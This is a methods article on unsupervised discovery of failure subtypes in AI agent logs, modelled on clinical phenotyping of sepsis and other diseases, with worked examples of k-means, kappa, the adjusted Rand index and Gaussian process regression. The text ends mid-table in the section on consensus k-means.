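# Unsupervised discovery of failure subtypes in AI system logs, and its model in clinical phenotyping

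## What subtype discovery is and what predefined labels hide

Subtype discovery is the search for distinct groups among cases that already share a label. Medical researchers use it to divide broad diagnoses. A newer and smaller body of work applies it to logs of AI system failures.

Sepsis, a standard medical example, is any life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a disordered response to infection, so two patients can share the diagnosis while different organs fail. Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) studied records from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*. They found one group of older patients with kidney trouble and another group with liver damage and shock. Neither severity nor site of infection alone could explain the difference.

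Predefined labels can similarly hide different causes of failure in AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps by running code, calling tools or editing files. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories, and 264 of them fell under "incomplete". When they grouped the failures by cause instead, those 264 spread over 163 groups. Some agents had kept planning a step without ever taking it, while others had stopped before delivering the file, so a developer who reads only the word "incomplete" cannot tell which repair to make. The tasks came from benchmarks, not from deployed use, and the groups are very fine. Given these totals, at least 62 of the 163 groups must contain only one "incomplete" failure.

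### The vocabulary

In medicine, a phenotype is a recognisable pattern of observable characteristics, such as a disease or a syndrome like sepsis. A subtype, which clinical papers also call a subphenotype, is a distinct group within a phenotype or within a broad class of failures. Seymour and colleagues call their groups phenotypes, which can confuse readers familiar with later work. Subtypes are latent, meaning that no field in the record names them, so researchers have to infer them from patterns in the recorded data.

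*From ICU Syndromes to ICU Subphenotypes* (Gordon, Alipanah-Lechner et al., 2024), a consensus report from a meeting of intensive-care researchers, distinguishes subphenotypes from subgroups. Any cutoff on any variable, such as age over 70, defines a subgroup. To form a subphenotype, patients must share a pattern of properties, and there must be a reliable way to tell them from other patients.

An AI system's log is the stored record of what the system received, did and produced, and the log of one agent run is called a trace. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report on a system for analysing agents at production scale, treats a trace as an ordered sequence of steps, each a message, a tool call or an observation.

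A failure mode is a way in which a system goes wrong in more than one run. Huang and colleagues define it somewhat differently, in three parts: a description of an error, a set of failures that fit the description, and a set of similar failures that do not. The third part keeps descriptions from becoming so broad that they fit everything, but the definition requires only one failure that fits the description.

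A failure taxonomy is a list of named failure modes with definitions. Experts can write one from experience, or someone can derive one from logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a largely manual way to derive one from logs. A reviewer reads the twenty most recent failed runs, takes open-ended notes, continues toward one hundred traces, and then clusters the notes into roughly five to ten classes. Software can also do the clustering. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) reports that the groups it built from RoboFail, a research dataset of robot failures, covered every failure mode on an expert list.

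### What a fixed list leaves out

Many failure labels record how a run ended but not why. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that labels in agent benchmarks often follow the benchmark's outcome, the pattern of coordination or whatever was visible at the end of the trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labelled runs with MAST, an existing taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, and separately recorded the phase of the run and the kind of state in which each error originated. Each of the frequent MAST labels covered between 4 and 11 different combinations of phase and state. Different labels also shared origins, with wrong reasoning about the state of the task among the three most common for all ten labels examined.

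Sometimes no predefined label fits what happened. In 25 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrating agent directs several others, the model provider's content filter blocked a call, and the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labeling scheme required a responsible agent for each run, so the existing labels attribute 4 of these failures to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents, mostly the one that browsed the web.

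Medical labels can also be incomplete because hospitals record diagnosis codes mainly for administration and payment. *Sepsis in silico* (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) reports that these codes have high specificity but low sensitivity for sepsis. A patient with the code probably has sepsis, but the codes miss many patients who have it. For example, a coder may miss a case because the physician wrote an older term.

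The harm from a broad label is clearest in drug trials. If a drug helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally, the average effect is zero and the trial fails. Vincent (2025), in *The 15th Anniversary of Life*, attributes much of the long run of negative sepsis trials to grouping different kinds of patients under an "umbrella diagnosis".

Training a better classifier on the same labels would not solve this. In supervised learning, an expert chooses a question, selects the inputs and labels each training example. The algorithm then learns the pattern that best predicts those labels. Lasko, Denny and Levy wrote in *Computational Phenotype Discovery Using Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2013) that supervised methods "find only the patterns that we choose to look for". A standard classifier with eight failure categories will assign a failure of a ninth kind to one of those eight.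 Dar's examples of agent problems include several that few people would have listed beforehand, such as an unnecessary step that recurs across thousands of runs without raising an error.

An unsupervised method takes records without their labels, along with some measure of similarity, and returns groups or patterns that people then interpret. People also choose the measurements, their scaling and usually the number of groups. Seymour and colleagues, for example, picked 29 variables partly because earlier work had linked them to sepsis. Because of these choices, Lasko and colleagues' hope that unsupervised discovery would be "unbiased" is too strong.

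### Embeddings and k-means

A patient described by 29 measurements is already a point in 29-dimensional space. A trace is mostly text, so a trained model must first convert it into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that lie close together. For example, "The agent never saved the report" and "the run ended before any output file existed" share few words but should have nearby embeddings.

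However, similarity in wording or topic doesn't always match similarity in cause. Huang and colleagues give the example of one agent that omits a CSV export after a data analysis and another that omits a JSON export after a database query, which is the same error in different settings. An agent that tries to write a file and fails also leaves a file missing, but it needs a different correction. Dar adds that, in practice, long blocks of code in a step can obscure the text that matters.

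The most common way to group such points is k-means. Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings had only two numbers and that six failures lay at these positions:

| Failure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, 2) | (7, 1) | (7, 3) | (7, 2) |

The analyst first chooses k, the number of clusters, here two. The algorithm starts with two provisional centres, say the positions of failures 3 and 6. It assigns every point to the nearer centre, which puts failures 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. Next it moves each centre to the average position of its members, (2, 2) and (7, 2), and repeats the assignment. No point changes cluster, so the algorithm stops. The sum of squared distances from the points to their centres, which k-means is designed to reduce, is 10.

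Different starting centres give a different result. If the algorithm starts with failures 1 and 6 as centres, failure 3 lies about 3.16 from failure 1 and 3 from failure 6, so it joins the cluster on the right. The centres move to (1, 2) and (6.25, 2), which leaves failure 3 even closer to the right-hand centre, and the algorithm stops with {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The sum of squared distances is 10.75, slightly worse than before. Analysts therefore run k-means from many starting positions and keep the result with the lowest sum. This guards against a poor start, but k-means set to find two clusters will return two from any cloud of distinct points, even if the cloud has no divisions in it.

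Subtype discovery is attractive for AI logs because it can require few language model calls. In the simplest version of Dar's system, k-means groups the embeddings of all steps without calling a language model. A language model then names each cluster from a small sample of its members, and new steps join the nearest existing cluster.

### Measuring agreement

Two runs of k-means grouped the same six failures differently, as two human readers easily could. Researchers use two common statistics to measure how closely such groupings agree.

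Cohen's kappa compares two labellings that use the same category names. With P for the share of items on which they agree and E for the share expected by chance,

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose one reader labels failures 1 to 3 "never acted" and 4 to 6 "never saved", while a second labels 1 and 2 "never acted" and 3 to 6 "never saved". They agree on five of six failures, so P = 5/6, or 0.83. The first reader uses each label for 3/6 of the failures, and the second uses "never acted" for 2/6 and "never saved" for 4/6, so the agreement expected by chance is (3/6 × 2/6) + (3/6 × 4/6) = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (5/6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.67.

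Clustering software numbers its clusters arbitrarily, though. Swapping the second reader's two labels would lower kappa to −0.67 without changing the groups. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem by counting pairs of items. In the notation of *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025), A is the number of pairs that the first grouping puts together, B the number that the second puts together, T the number that both put together, and M the total number of pairs.

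The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, whether by joining the pair or by separating it. Unrelated groupings can score high on it; according to *Comparing high dimensional partitions, with the Coclustering Adjusted Rand Index* (2017), its values for random groupings bunch close to 1. The adjusted version subtracts the value of T expected by chance, AB/M, and divides by the largest improvement over chance:

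ARI = (T − AB/M) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/M).

For the two k-means results:

- {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} contain 3 + 3 pairs, so A = 6.
- {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} contain 1 + 6 pairs, so B = 7.
- Both groupings join 1 with 2, and 4, 5 and 6 with one another, so T = 4.
- Six items form 15 pairs, so M = 15 and AB/M = 42/15 = 2.8.

The adjusted Rand index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, whereas the plain Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. The adjusted index is much lower than the readers' kappa because, although they disagree only about failure 3, moving it changes whether it shares a group with each of the other five failures.

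In larger collections, the adjusted Rand index can miss disagreements about rare failures. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) shows that the index mainly reflects agreement on the large clusters. If one method divides 100 failures into groups of 50, 46 and 4, and another merges the group of 4 into the group of 46, the index is 0.93. That is a high score, even though the second method has lost a failure mode.

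### The parallel with medicine and where it may break

The case for borrowing from clinical research rests on a set of correspondences.

| In medicine | In AI logs | Role in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Run | The case to group |
| Measurement, such as a blood test | Log event, such as a tool call | What the record contains |
| Diagnosis code | Harm or error category | The label fixed in advance |
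| Treatment response | Response to a fix | Evidence that a difference between groups matters |

The analogy with clinical phenotyping could fail because developers replace AI systems every few months, while human physiology does not change that quickly. Seymour and colleagues derived their groups from patients seen from 2010 to 2012, and found similar proportions when they assigned patients from a 1998 to 2000 trial to the same groups. Agents show less continuity. In the benchmark-derived tests of Huang and colleagues, the model GLM-5 produced failures in 35 distinct groups and its successor GLM-5.2 in only 6, although the two searches did not use matched tasks. Some failure modes carry over. Among nine pairs of agents that differed only in model version or in the surrounding software, four shared at least one failure group, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs. Nine pairs is a small sample,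 however, and Dar warns that an old taxonomy can become a "stale lens" on new data.

The other difference favours AI research. An engineer can rerun an agent on the same task or an altered one, which a clinician cannot do with a patient's episode of sepsis. Huang and colleagues built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger of a failure but changed the domain, the data or the output format, and checked whether the same agent repeated its error. Deployment logs are harder to replay because the user and outside systems were part of the original run.

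Medicine has not settled on when a discovered group should be called a subtype. Gordon and colleagues ask for groups that researchers can reliably tell apart, and add that a grouping will affect care only if it separates patients by their response to treatment as well as by their prognosis. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis*, include reproducibility across populations in the definition, and report that sepsis groupings based on routine admission data have met that standard inconsistently. A review of steroid treatment for pneumonia, *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids*, suggests that it may be more practical to call every selection of patients a subgroup and focus on how researchers arrived at it. For AI logs, a demanding standard would require that a group of failures recur in new data and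 respond to a fix that leaves other failures unchanged.

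## Turning irregular medical records into comparable patient descriptions

K-means can compare two patients only if their records list the same measurements in the same order. Hospital records rarely come in that form. One patient may have forty blood sugar readings from a week in intensive care and no cholesterol test, while another has three cholesterol tests spread over six years. The forty readings can't be paired with the three tests in any natural way, and k-means can't calculate a distance for a test that only one patient had.

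Common ways of making irregular records comparable lose information. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) describes how analysts traditionally divide time into equal bins and fill the empty ones with estimates. Seymour and colleagues also used this filling-in, called imputation, in their sepsis study. Wide bins hide rapid changes, but narrowing them leaves most of them empty. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead used padding, adding zeros to shorter intensive-care records so that all had the same length. It also left out patients with more than 80 time points, which kept about 75% of the data. However, the added zeros are not measurements, and the patients with the longest stays may be the ones whose illness took an unusual course.

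In 2013, Lasko and colleagues instead treated each patient's measurements as scattered samples from an unobserved continuous curve, inferred the curve, and then described its shape with a fixed set of numbers.

### Inferring a curve from scattered measurements

Lasko and colleagues used 4,368 records from Vanderbilt University, 2,194 from patients with gout and 2,174 from patients with acute leukaemia. From each record they took only the measurements of uric acid concentration in the blood. Each patient had at least two readings, taken hours to years apart. Uric acid is a waste product that rises in both diseases for different reasons. In gout, genetic and environmental factors keep it high, and crystals form in the joints. In leukaemia, constant turnover of white blood cells raises it, and chemotherapy can cause a sudden surge. The researchers used diagnosis codes to select the records but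 withheld them from the learning procedure, so that they could later test whether its output distinguished the two diseases.

They inferred each curve by Gaussian process regression. This method starts with a probability distribution over all continuous curves and updates it with a patient's measurements. The result is a best estimate for every moment, along with a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. The analyst supplies a covariance function, which sets how closely the values at two times should resemble each other. Of about twenty candidates, the rational quadratic function fitted best. Hodapp (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Computational Phenotyping*, rebuilt the method as open-source software and wrote the function as

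k(t, t′) = σ² [1 + (t − t′)² / (2ατ²)]^(−α).

Here σ² is the variance of the curve, τ sets the time scale, and a smaller α keeps values at distant times more strongly correlated. The more common squared exponential function, σ² exp(−(t − t′)² / (2τ²)), falls much faster as the times move apart. With σ and α set to 1 and τ to 2 days, two values eight days apart have a covariance of 0.11 under the rational quadratic and 0.0003 under the squared exponential. The slower decline suits uric acid, which responds to several processes with different time scales.

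For a chosen time t*, the estimate and its variance are

μ(t*) = k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

v(t*) = k(t*, t*) − k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k*.

The list y holds the patient's measured values, K holds the covariances between all pairs of measurement times, and k* holds the covariances between t* and each measurement time. The term s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose a patient has a single reading, 2 standard deviations above the population average, and s² is 0.25. With the rational quadratic settings above, the formulas give:

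| Days from the reading | Covariance with the reading | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

Eight days from the reading, the estimate is almost back to the population average of 0, and the variance is nearly what it would be with no reading.

Such a covariance function applies the same time scales to the whole record, which suits leukaemia badly. During treatment, uric acid can rise sharply and then drop when the patient receives a drug to lower it. A regression fitted to these swings treats uric acid as volatile at all times, so it overestimates the uncertainty in quiet periods. Lasko and colleagues therefore warped time before fitting the curves. In the form Hodapp gives, they replaced each gap of d days between neighbouring measurements with the cube root of d, also in days, so 27 days became 3 days and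 one hour became about 8 hours.

The warping relies on doctors measuring uric acid more often when it is changing quickly. Lasko and colleagues chose the warping function by judging which results looked reasonable, and Lasko later told Hodapp by email that the assumption does not hold for every medical test. *An additive Gaussian process regression model for interpretable non-parametric analysis* instead stretches time around a known event, such as disease onset, so that rapid change can occur only near it. This does not rely on the testing schedule, but it requires a date of onset, which many records lack.

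### From curves to a fixed list of numbers

Lasko and colleagues calculated the estimate and its standard deviation once per day, from 15 days before the first measurement to 15 days after the last. They cut random 30-day patches out of each curve, about 50 for every year it covered, and rescaled each patch to the same average and spread so that it kept the shape of the changes but not their level. Because the patches came from anywhere in the record, a steep rise counted as the same pattern whether it occurred in the first month or the third year.

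An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input, then learned recurring shapes from the patches. It converts a patch x into a list of activations, h = s(Wx + b), where s maps every number to between 0 and 1, and then reconstructs the patch as x̂ = Vh + c. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to bring x̂ close to x. Each row of W is a learned feature, and its activation measures how strongly that feature is present in the patch.

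An ordinary autoencoder would penalise all errors equally, including errors on days when the curve was little more than a guess. Lasko and colleagues divided each error by the uncertainty of that day's estimate. In its usual form, the loss for one patch is

Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² / uⱼ²,

where j runs over the 30 days and uⱼ is the standard deviation on day j. An error of 1 costs 4 where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 where it is 2.

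With 100 features and only 30 inputs, the network could have copied each patch without learning anything general. Two further penalties discouraged this, one on large weights and one on features whose average activation differed from a chosen low target. The activation penalty made the autoencoder sparse, meaning most features were nearly inactive for any given patch. A second sparse autoencoder, also with 100 features, took the first one's activations as input and used the plain squared error.

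The first layer learned simple shapes such as ramps, edges and spikes. Sixteen features were nearly identical upward ramps and another sixteen were downward ramps. Lasko and colleagues thought the sparsity penalty probably caused this duplication, because dividing a common pattern among sixteen features keeps the average activation of each one low. The number of learned features therefore does not indicate how many distinct patterns the disease has.

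Finally, they combined each patient's patches by keeping the largest rescaled activation for each feature and adding five summaries of the patches' average levels, such as the mean and the range. This gave every patient the same 105 measures, regardless of record length. Length still has some influence, because a longer record has more patches and so more chances of a large maximum.

### What the learned features showed

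To test the features, Lasko and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish gout from leukaemia and tried them on 1,264 patients they had set aside. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient with one disease above a randomly chosen patient with the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Input to the classifier | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
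|---|---|
| First-layer learned features | 0.972 (0.968–0.979) |
| Second-layer learned features | 0.972 (0.968–0.979) |
| Eleven features designed by an expert | 0.974 (0.966–0.981) |
| Mean uric acid alone | 0.932 (0.922–0.944) |

The learned features performed as well as those designed for this task by an expert who knew both diseases. However, the task was easy, as the result for the mean alone shows. Also, no classifier used the 100 shape features without the five summaries of level, so the gain from the shapes alone is unknown.

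Lasko and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map, to look for subtypes within each disease, because a good AUC does not establish that subtypes exist. With the learned features, the gout and leukaemia patients each appeared to fall into several groups. With the expert features, the two diseases occupied different areas of the map, but without the colours marking the diagnoses, a viewer would have seen little more than one large cluster. Lasko and colleagues suspected that the groups within each disease largely reflected differences in treatment, and possibly also differences in the underlying disease.

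The map is weak evidence for clusters. T-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, which tends to emphasise clumps and makes the overall layout unreliable. The result also depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count as close. Lasko and colleagues optimised it separately for each map, using 20 for the learned features and 5 for the expert ones, so part of the contrast between the maps could come from the setting. They did not run a clustering algorithm on the features or check whether the same groups appeared in other patients.

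Hodapp's results are a further reason for caution. He applied his version to a liver enzyme in 3,553 hospital admissions of patients with heart failure or chronic liver disease. The first layer again learned edges and ramps, but the classifiers scored an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the structure in the t-SNE maps had no clear relation to the diagnoses. Hodapp could not explain the failure. It shows that plausible-looking features can be useless for telling two diseases apart. It does not refute the original study, because Hodapp changed the test, the diseases and the hospital, and did not retune the warping.

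Lasko and Mesa (2019), in *Computational Phenotype Discovery via Probabilistic Independence*, extended the use of continuous curves to 2,314 variables in 30,000 records from patients with signs of liver disease. For billing codes, which have dates but no values, the curve represented the code's frequency over time. Full Gaussian process regression was too slow at this scale, so they used faster approximations that gave no uncertainty estimates. About 80 to 90% of the 500 patterns they found were recognisable as specific diseases. Lasko and Mesa also rejected the practice of judging phenotypes by predictive accuracy, because a powerful model can predict well from many different descriptions of the same patients, including ones that match no disease mechanism.

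### When a cluster describes care

Lasko and Mesa entered a flat curve at the population median for any blood test a patient had never had. This treats an untested patient as a typical one, although the doctor may have had a good reason not to order the test. Informative observation means that whether and when someone recorded a value carries information about the case. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, use the term only for the timing and frequency of measurements, and call the significance of a value's presence or absence "informative presence". They cite research by Agniel and colleagues in which the timing of a laboratory test predicted mortality better than its result did.

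Doctors test more often when they are worried. A clustering algorithm may therefore separate closely watched patients from the rest, and the groups could be mistaken for severe and mild forms of the disease. Albers, Elhadad and colleagues (2018) warn in *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* that health records represent "our observation and actions on the patient". Testing schedules also mean different things in different settings. Staff measured blood glucose four to six times a day in the comatose, tube-fed intensive-care patients they studied, largely regardless of the patient's condition. Outpatients had the same test when they fell ill, for screening, or to monitor chronic disease.

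The fitted smooth curve still contains this information. In the example with a single reading, the estimate returned to the average as time from the reading increased. A long gap between tests can therefore appear in the curve as a gradual slope, however the patient's uric acid actually changed. The uncertainty-weighted loss reduces, but does not eliminate, the influence of these stretches.

Another option is to model the testing pattern openly. Mikalsen, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *Time series cluster kernels to exploit informative missingness and incomplete label information*, describe a record by two tables, one with the values X and one, R, with a 1 wherever a value exists and a 0 wherever it is missing. If Y indicates whether a patient has the disease, missingness is informative when

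p(R | Y = 1) ≠ p(R | Y = 0).

In their model, each cluster has a typical value for every variable at every time, and a probability β that the variable was recorded then. An observed entry multiplies the likelihood of membership by β and by the probability density of its value, while a missing entry multiplies it by 1 − β. Imputation would discard the evidence from whether a variable was recorded, because it replaces the gaps with estimates and treats them like real measurements.

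Gaps in a record can be very strong evidence of which cluster a patient belongs to. Suppose patients in one cluster have a certain test in 90% of hours and patients in another have it in 20%. Each hour without the test favours the second cluster by 8 to 1 (0.8 to 0.1), so three such hours favour it by 512 to 1, even before any measured values are included. If hospital policy causes the difference in testing, the model will mostly sort patients by hospital.

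Whether to use such information depends on the purpose. Sisk and colleagues recommend it for predicting outcomes, where only accuracy matters, but note that a model may transfer poorly to a hospital with different testing protocols. The same information is harder to interpret in a subtype, which is supposed to describe the illness. *Enhancing Phenotype Discovery in Electronic Health Records through Prior Knowledge-Guided Unsupervised Learning* (2025) found an apparent subtype of uncontrolled asthma marked by signs of a particular kind of inflammation, but also by heavy use of medication and health care. These patients may have more severe disease, or they may just see doctors more often. A useful check would be to cluster patients on the testing pattern alone and calculate the adjusted Rand index between those groups and the main ones. High agreement would mean that the testing pattern alone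 could reproduce the supposed subtypes.

### When patients arrive at different stages

Even when patients are tested regularly, their records begin at different points in the disease. Chen, Krishnan and Sontag (2021), in *Clustering Interval-Censored Time-Series for Disease Phenotyping*, call this delayed entry. It is part of interval censoring, in which the record covers only some of the disease's course. Distance from a hospital, the cost of care and mistrust of doctors can delay a first visit. If an algorithm aligns patients by their first visit, it may return groups that differ only in how far the disease had advanced by then.

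Chen and colleagues tested their solution partly on synthetic patients from two subtypes. For one of the markers, the true value at disease stage t was 1/(1 + exp(−(t − 4))) in subtype 1 and 1/(1 + exp(−(t − 1))) in subtype 2. These formulas give, for three patients with two visits one unit of time apart and no measurement noise:

| Patient | Subtype | Stage at first visit | Marker at the two visits |
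|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.12, 0.27 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0.73, 0.88 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.73, 0.88 |

On these values, k-means would put B with C and leave A apart, although A and B have the same subtype.

The model of Chen and colleagues, SubLign, gives each patient a delay δ as well as a subtype. For a marker that rises along an S-shaped curve, the expected value at time x after the first visit is

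y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀(x + δ) + β₁))).

A neural network converts each patient's series into a short list of numbers, z, and a second network calculates β₀ and β₁ from z. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first tries a grid of possible delays for each patient and keeps the one that fits best, then adjusts the networks with those delays held fixed. The calculation leaves out missing values. After training, k-means groups the patients by z, which should describe the form of the disease separately from its stage.

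In the equation, a delay only adds β₀δ to β₁, so on a single marker a late arrival can look exactly like a patient whose curve started higher, as B and C do. Several markers help because the same delay has to fit all of them. In the synthetic data, a third marker distinguishes patient B, whose value is close to 1, from patient C, whose value is close to 0. Chen and colleagues proved that delays and subtypes can be recovered from noiseless data under certain conditions, including that each subtype has at least one patient who entered with no delay.

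On 1,000 synthetic patients with four visits each, SubLign's groups had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.94 with the true subtypes. The same model without alignment scored 0.81, with large variation between trials, and a method that ran k-means first and then aligned the patients scored 0.67. On real data from 423 people with Parkinson's disease and 196 healthy volunteers, the three methods scored 0.58, 0.42 and 0.05. These last scores measure only how well the methods separated patients from healthy people, which is easier to verify than subtypes of the disease.

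Real records don't include the true delays, so Chen and colleagues created artificial ones to test the model. They took heart failure patients whose records were not used to train the model and removed either the first or the last year of each record. The model should infer a later entry when the first year is missing. It did so for 71% of patients, compared with 58% for the k-means method and about 50% expected from guessing. This is a modest success, given that the artificial difference was a whole year.

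SubLign also assumes that the delay is unrelated to the subtype, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge can easily be false. People with a subtype that causes sudden, painful symptoms would go to hospital early, whereas people with a slow one could wait. The time of entry would then be informative, like the timing of a test, and correcting for it could remove part of the difference between the subtypes.

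### Methods that take irregular records directly

Later methods often combine inferring curves, learning features and forming groups. *Identifying acute illness phenotypes via deep temporal interpolation and clustering network* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses six vital signs from the first six hours of 75,762 hospital admissions. Its network learns to interpolate the irregular readings onto regular times, compresses the result into 128 numbers, and reconstructs the readings at their original times so that the error can be measured. A further stage adjusts the 128 numbers and the cluster assignments together. A vital sign that is missing altogether must still be imputed, using its average value at admission.

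Ren and colleagues found four groups of patients. One had early and persistent low blood pressure, but its three-year mortality was 18%, compared with 25% in the group with the most chronic disease. This distinction between acute and lasting illness looks useful, but it may partly reflect which patients had scheduled surgery. In the low blood pressure group, 57% had early surgery and only 43% were emergency admissions, whereas 95% of the group with the most chronic disease were emergency admissions. Any separation between groups on the final t-SNE maps is also partly a result of training, because the clustering stage trains the network to produce numbers that form groups.

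Two successors from 2025 and 2026 avoid interpolation. *NPCNet* (Tsai, Limbud and colleagues, 2026) turns the first six hours of an intensive-care record into a text-like sequence of tokens in time order. Each token combines a variable's name with the range its reading falls in, so a very low systolic blood pressure becomes "SBP-1". Repeated tests produce repeated tokens, which preserves how often staff measured each variable. However, the encoding keeps only the order of the readings, not the time between them.

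NPCNet is also not fully unsupervised. During training on intensive-care records from Boston, it moves patients with the same status at discharge (alive or dead) closer together and those with different statuses further apart. A difference in survival between its groups is therefore weaker evidence for a subtype than it would be if training had not used the outcome. *T-Phenotype* (Qin, van der Schaar and Lee, 2023) also needs outcome labels, although its method of converting irregular series into lists of equal length does not.

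*Latent Factor Point Processes for Patient Representation in Electronic Health Records* (2025) uses the times of events to estimate the rates at which different events occur in each record, converts these rates into an embedding, and groups patients with k-means. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, k-means recovers every patient's group if the groups differ enough in their patterns of events. One part of the required difference shrinks with the fifth root of the shortest record's duration, so halving that part requires the shortest record to be 32 times as long. The patterns that separate the groups may come from the disease or from the care.

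### The same problems in AI logs

None of these clinical studies tested its method on software logs, but the problems they address all have counterparts there. The most obvious is unequal length, since one agent may finish in 8 steps and another in 300. Averaging the embeddings of all steps would give both runs the same number of values, but a single decisive mistake would make up one eighth of the first average and one three-hundredth of the second. Taking short windows of steps and keeping the strongest activation of each feature, as Lasko and colleagues did with their patches, would keep a rare mistake visible. The longer run would still have more chances of a high maximum, so an analyst would need to check that the clusters do not merely reflect run length.

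Gaussian processes are less likely to transfer to AI system logs. They suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as memory use or response time, but no meaningful value lies halfway between searching for a file and editing it. Tsai and colleagues' token sequences are a closer match because a trace is already an ordered sequence of events.

Delayed entry occurs when a log starts partway through a conversation. A user may resume an old session, another system may hand over a half-finished task, or data collection may begin while a run is in progress. Runs that share nothing except a missing beginning could then form a cluster. SubLign's correction would require failures to develop along a common curve, which might be reasonable for an agent that gradually runs out of memory but not for a chat that keeps changing topic. Engineers could instead align runs on a recorded event, such as the first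 error message, but that would leave out every failure without one, just as aligning patients by date of death leaves out survivors.

Informative observation is probably the hardest of these problems to see, because many log fields, such as crash reports, user complaints and reviewers' notes, are empty until something goes wrong. Some software also starts recording more detail after a warning, much as a doctor orders more tests. If an algorithm treats empty fields as similar values, it will group together failures that set off no alarm, even if their causes differ, and it cannot group failures that leave no trace in the log. Unlike doctors, engineers can address this by recording the same fields at every step for a random sample of runs, whether or not anything seems wrong, and then checking which clusters from the ordinary logs also appear in that sample.

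## Grouping patients into subtypes

Once every patient has the same list of measurements, an algorithm can sort patients into groups. Consensus k-means runs k-means on many subsets of the patients and finds the groupings that recur across them. Latent class analysis fits a statistical model to the whole population and gives each patient a probability of belonging to each group. Seymour and colleagues used consensus k-means for their main sepsis result and latent class analysis to check it.

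### Preparing the sepsis data

Their project was called SENECA, short for Sepsis Endotyping in Emergency Care. They searched 1,309,025 hospital encounters between 2010 and 2012 for adults with a suspected infection and failing organs within six hours of arrival. They counted an infection as suspected if the patient had a body fluid culture and was given antibiotics. Organ failure meant at least 2 points on the SOFA score, which rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. This left 20,189 cases from 16,552 people, some of whom came to hospital more than once.

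The 29 variables were all routine: age, sex, existing illnesses, vital signs such as heart rate, and blood tests of inflammation and organ function. For each one, Seymour and colleagues took the most abnormal value from the first six hours. This is much simpler than fitting a curve, but it discards the order of the readings, and frequent testing again raises the chance of recording an extreme value.

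*Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes* (Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 variables were missing in more than 20% of SENECA patients, and 12 of those in more than half. Seymour and colleagues filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other values and adds random variation. Repeating the process gives several completed datasets, and the differences between them show how uncertain the predictions are. According to Yoon and colleagues, the SENECA clustering seems to have used only one of 11 such datasets, in which case it treated predicted values the same as measured ones. Seymour and colleagues did repeat the analysis without variables that were often missing, such as C-reactive protein, and found similar groups.

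The scale of each variable also matters, because k-means adds up squared differences. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, ranged from 1.0 to 2.2 mg/dL across the middle half of patients, a difference whose square is 1.44. Platelet counts ranged from 130 to 256 across the same share of patients, and even half that difference has a square of 3,969. On the raw numbers, creatinine would have almost no effect on the grouping compared with platelets. Analysts therefore rescale each variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. SENECA also took logarithms of skewed variables, so that a rise in a liver enzyme from 30 to 60 counts as much as a rise from 60 to 120.

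### Consensus k-means

Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, developed the procedure for data on gene activity. They reasoned that if patients come from distinct populations, a different sample from the same populations should produce similar clusters. Researchers rarely have a second sample, so they imitate one by drawing random subsets of the data they have. They cluster each subset and then calculate, for every pair of patients i and j,

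C(i, j) = Σₕ Gₕ(i, j) / Σₕ Iₕ(i, j).

Here Iₕ is 1 if subset h contains both patients and 0 otherwise, and Gₕ is 1 if the algorithm also put them in the same cluster. C is the share of subsets containing both patients in which the algorithm clustered them together. Values near 0 or 1 indicate a stable grouping.

The six failures from the k-means example show how this works. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six. Running k-means with two clusters on each subset, and keeping the best result every time, gives these values:

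| Pair | Share of runs together |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 |
| Any two of 4, 5 and 6 | 1.00 |
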